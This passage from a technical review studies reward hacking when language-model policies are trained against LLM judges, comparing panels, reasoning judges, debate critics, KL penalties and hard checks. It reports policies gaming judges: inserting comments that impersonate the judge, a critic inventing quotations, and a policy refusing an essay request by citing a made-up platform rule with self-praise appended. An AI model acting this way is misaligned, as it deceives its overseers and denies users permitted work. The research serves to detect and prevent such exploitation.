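Zhou's figures show both effects. Before training, the three judges separately accepted 65%, 48% and 76% of wrong answers. If their mistakes had been unrelated, all three would have accepted the same wrong answer 24% of the time, but they did so 44% of the time. After training, the separate rates were 91%, 57% and 92%, so all three would have accepted 47% of wrong answers even if their mistakes had been unrelated. By then the main problem was that each judge was accepting more wrong answers.

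Using the panel as the reward didn't help either. During training, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. For a larger Qwen judge that wasn't used in the reward, the share rose from 56% to 85%.

Panels can still choose well among answers from models that weren't trained to fool them. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of models selected answers at least as well as every trained verifier on four benchmarks. This supports using other judges for monitoring, but it is weak evidence that they would work as a training reward.

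### Judges that reason

Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its ratings of replies to everyday requests. Some of these smaller judges gave a rating immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do partly by copying the gold judge's. The reward was the average of the possible ratings from 0 to 9, weighted by their token probabilities. The policies trained on this reward had between four and eight billion parameters.

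Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually exploited it. The training judge's score approached the maximum of 9 while the gold judge's score fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's score kept rising, fastest after 700 to 1,000 training steps.

Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, a Llama-3.1-8B policy refused, citing a made-up platform rule against writing essays. It then added a line marking the end of the response, followed by a note praising the refusal as correct. The gold judge accepted the invented rule and gave the reply a high score. Liu and colleagues inspected over 100 of the policy's outputs and found that it did this consistently. On Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks, the policy scored 89.6% with GPT-4.1 as the judge, higher than Gemini 2.5.

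At least for this policy, then, much of the apparent success came from fooling the gold judge as well as the training judge. This may have happened because the training judge had learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning, and a close imitation is likely to have the same weaknesses. Reasoning judges that learned only from the gold judge's ratings led to ordinary exploitation, with high training scores and low gold scores.

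A judge's agreement with the gold judge on labelled examples didn't predict whether policies would exploit it in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the four-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect), yet the gold judge rated the policies trained with it far lower. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge detailed criteria for each request raised its agreement to 0.90 but still didn't prevent exploitation.

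The strongest reasoning judges wrote about 980 tokens per rating, and hosting them took as many GPUs as training the policy. Judges that wrote 43 tokens were easier to exploit than those that wrote 200. Reasoning probably makes a judge harder to exploit, but these results don't show that it makes the policy better. A developer who tries a reasoning judge should check the policy with people or known correct answers, not only with another language model.

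### Adding a critic

In a debate, a second player points out flaws in an answer before the judge decides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both roles. It answered a competition mathematics problem as the solver, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. A frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

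The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, much larger than the policies in most of this research. These were its best accuracies on problems held out from training:

| Training reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The results later in training matter more than the 2-point gain. With the judge alone, accuracy fell as training continued, and the judge's verdicts tracked correctness less and less. The policy learned to insert comments impersonating the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the policy kept most of its gains.

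Debate is attractive where having the judge solve the problem first would fail. This judge solved only 67% of the problems on its own, fewer than the trained policy did. If it did no better on the problems the policy got wrong, the ceiling on its false-positive rate would have been at least 0.33. A critic as capable as the policy can find a mistake the judge would have missed.

But the critic can exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also cut off some useful explanations. Kenton and colleagues also tried critics that did not train alongside the solver, and these did no better than having no critic. Debate took more training steps because half of each batch trained the critic and the learning rate had to be four times lower.

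The study's closest approximation to a one-token judge was a weakened judge that could not reason privately and had to reply in under 50 words. The critic often bluffed this judge, for example by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critique restored accuracy to nearly that of the normal judge with a critic. A developer could put the critique in a yes-or-no judge's prompt and give the critic a reward of 1 − *p*, but the study didn't test this.

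### Limiting the optimization

If a judge is reliable only for answers like those the policy wrote at the start, one response is to keep the policy close to where it started. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy *π* has moved from its starting version, *π*_ref, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty.

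The evidence on this penalty is mixed. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 with their 14-billion-parameter judge, and the policy exploited the judge at every strength. But the penalty restrained the policy that had learned to write brackets and HTML tags. Gradient regularization, which favours policies where the training objective has a small gradient, also restrained that policy and gave better final accuracy.

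One explanation is that the penalty depends on how far the policy moves from its starting point, whatever the direction. Strings of brackets are very improbable under the starting policy, so they incur a large penalty. A fluent solution with a wrong step, like most of the accepted errors in Wang's runs, may incur almost none. None of the yes-probability experiments compared runs with and without the penalty.

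Early stopping has the same aim. Rentschler and Roberts note that stopping when validation accuracy peaks avoids the collapse, but leaves the judge as easy to exploit as before. It also requires gold labels, because the reward curve does not show when to stop.

A cap on the reward removes the incentive to turn an accepted answer into an emphatic one. With a cap of 0.90, yes-probabilities of 0.91, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999 all become 0.90, and the policy learns nothing from that group. The cap is most useful if the reward is the logit gap. It still lets the policy earn more reward by raising a wrong answer's score from 0.30 to 0.85. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation can also undermine the cap. If the lowest score in the group were 0.89 instead of 0.91, that answer would get an advantage of −1.73 for being 0.01 below the others. The pilot that compared reward shapes didn't measure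 exploitation, so the case for a cap rests on this arithmetic.

### Combining the judge with a hard check

For many tasks, a program can reject some answers with certainty, even if it can't confirm that the rest are good. It might check that code compiles, that a quotation appears in the source, or that a solution ends in a number. The developer must decide how to combine this check with the judge.

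Adding a judge's score to a correctness score is risky. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a policy wrote small programs, and its reward was the sum of a structural check, a test score and half of a judge's rating. An output that failed the check could still get 0.4 from the judge, for a total reward of 0.2. If every other output in the group got zero, GRPO would reinforce the broken one. Tam and colleagues call this a gradient leak.

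They describe the leak after a run in which the share of outputs that failed the check jumped from 2.6% to 28.6% within two steps. The leak may not have caused the jump, because they write that the system discarded failed outputs before the judge scored them. They suspect that the judge had been rewarding code split into many helper functions, and that this style led the policy to write code without the function name the check required.

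Either way, they are right to advise giving no judge reward to an answer that fails the check, or using the judge only to rank the answers that pass. With log *p*, though, "no reward" can't mean zero, because log *p* is never above zero and a failed answer would get the best score in the group. A failed answer should get the lowest possible reward, such as −13.8, which is the value of log *p* when *p* is clipped at one in a million.

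*What Broke & Why* (2026) gradually scales rewards that encourage good behaviour by multiplying them by *f*σ(*f*), where *f* is a correctness score. The factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer and 0.73 for a fully correct one. The paper warns that this method stalls on very hard tasks, where almost every answer gets none of these rewards.

The opposite arrangement uses a learned score only when the check has nothing to teach. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, trained on mathematics with an answer checker. If a group contained both right and wrong answers, the checker alone supplied the reward. If every answer was wrong, a trained model scored the individual steps, and each step got credit for its own score and those of the steps after it. These are the accuracies for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy:

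| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer checker only | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Product of step scores only | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Product of step scores when every answer fails | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| Step-by-step credit only | 67.7% | 34.0% |
| Step-by-step credit when every answer fails | 72.1% | 41.6% |

The gate prevented nearly all the damage from the learned score, but the best version beat using the checker alone by only 1 to 2 points. With a seven-billion-parameter policy, the gain was 0 to 0.7 points on the same tests.

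The gate also leaves the learned score as the only way to rank attempts when all of them are wrong, which is where the risk is greatest. Before training, the smaller policy failed every attempt on 46% of the training problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. On such problems, training moves the policy toward whichever wrong answer scores best. Agrawal, Liu and Huang acknowledge that biases in the step scorer can still affect training there. A yes-or-no judge used in place of the step scorer would have the same problem.

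### Revising the instruction during training

A developer who already labels answers from the current policy can also use those labels to retune the judge's instruction. This can fix a mistake that the judge is able to spot once it is pointed out. Tam and colleagues did this by hand. They told their judge to check that the named function appeared in the code, and added two scored examples of bad code, one of which was missing the function. They also advise using a program to enforce any rule that can be checked that way.

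Rewording the prompt won't help if the judge can't recognize the error. Liu and colleagues' original prompt already told the judge to look for text written to win a high score. After finding the fake refusals, they rewrote the prompt several times to target this pattern, but the judge, gpt-oss-120b, still failed to detect it.

A better instruction for the judge also doesn't undo what the policy has learned. GRPO can discourage a habit only if some answers in the group lack it. Once all eight answers make the same invented claim, a judge that penalizes the claim lowers all eight scores and leaves their order much the same. Going back to a checkpoint from before the habit spread and continuing with the new instruction is usually better.

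The developer has to test each revision of the judge on recent answers that the optimizer hasn't used, and on older ones to check that it hasn't become worse at catching earlier mistakes. The developer also has to refit the Platt constants and rescore some saved answers so that the false-positive rates before and after the change are comparable.

Labelling 100 accepted answers every 20 updates takes 700 labels over a run of 150 updates. In mathematics, those labels would probably be more useful as true answers in the judge's prompt. For essays or advice, which have no single true answer, the best use for the labels may be to revise the instruction.

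### What to try first

This order puts cheap remedies and those with the most relevant evidence first:

1. **Give failed answers the lowest reward.** Use every check that a program can make reliably, and don't let the judge's score compensate for a failure.
2. **Add true answers.** Start with a random 10% of the questions, particularly if the trainer divides by the standard deviation. Keep a separate labelled set for deciding when to stop.
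3. **Have the judge solve the problems blind.** First measure its accuracy on questions that the policy gets wrong. At 95%, it can accept at most 5% of wrong answers. At 60%, the ceiling is 40%, which is too high to offer much protection.
4. **Try a drift penalty.** Compare two or three strengths by their gold accuracy, since the penalty can also slow real improvement.
5. **Let the judge reason, then add a critic.** These cost the most, so they make sense mainly for open-ended tasks or for policies that are better at the task than the judge.
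6. **Revise the instruction** when the labelled answers reveal a mistake that a sentence can describe.

Extra judges are more useful for monitoring than as part of the reward.
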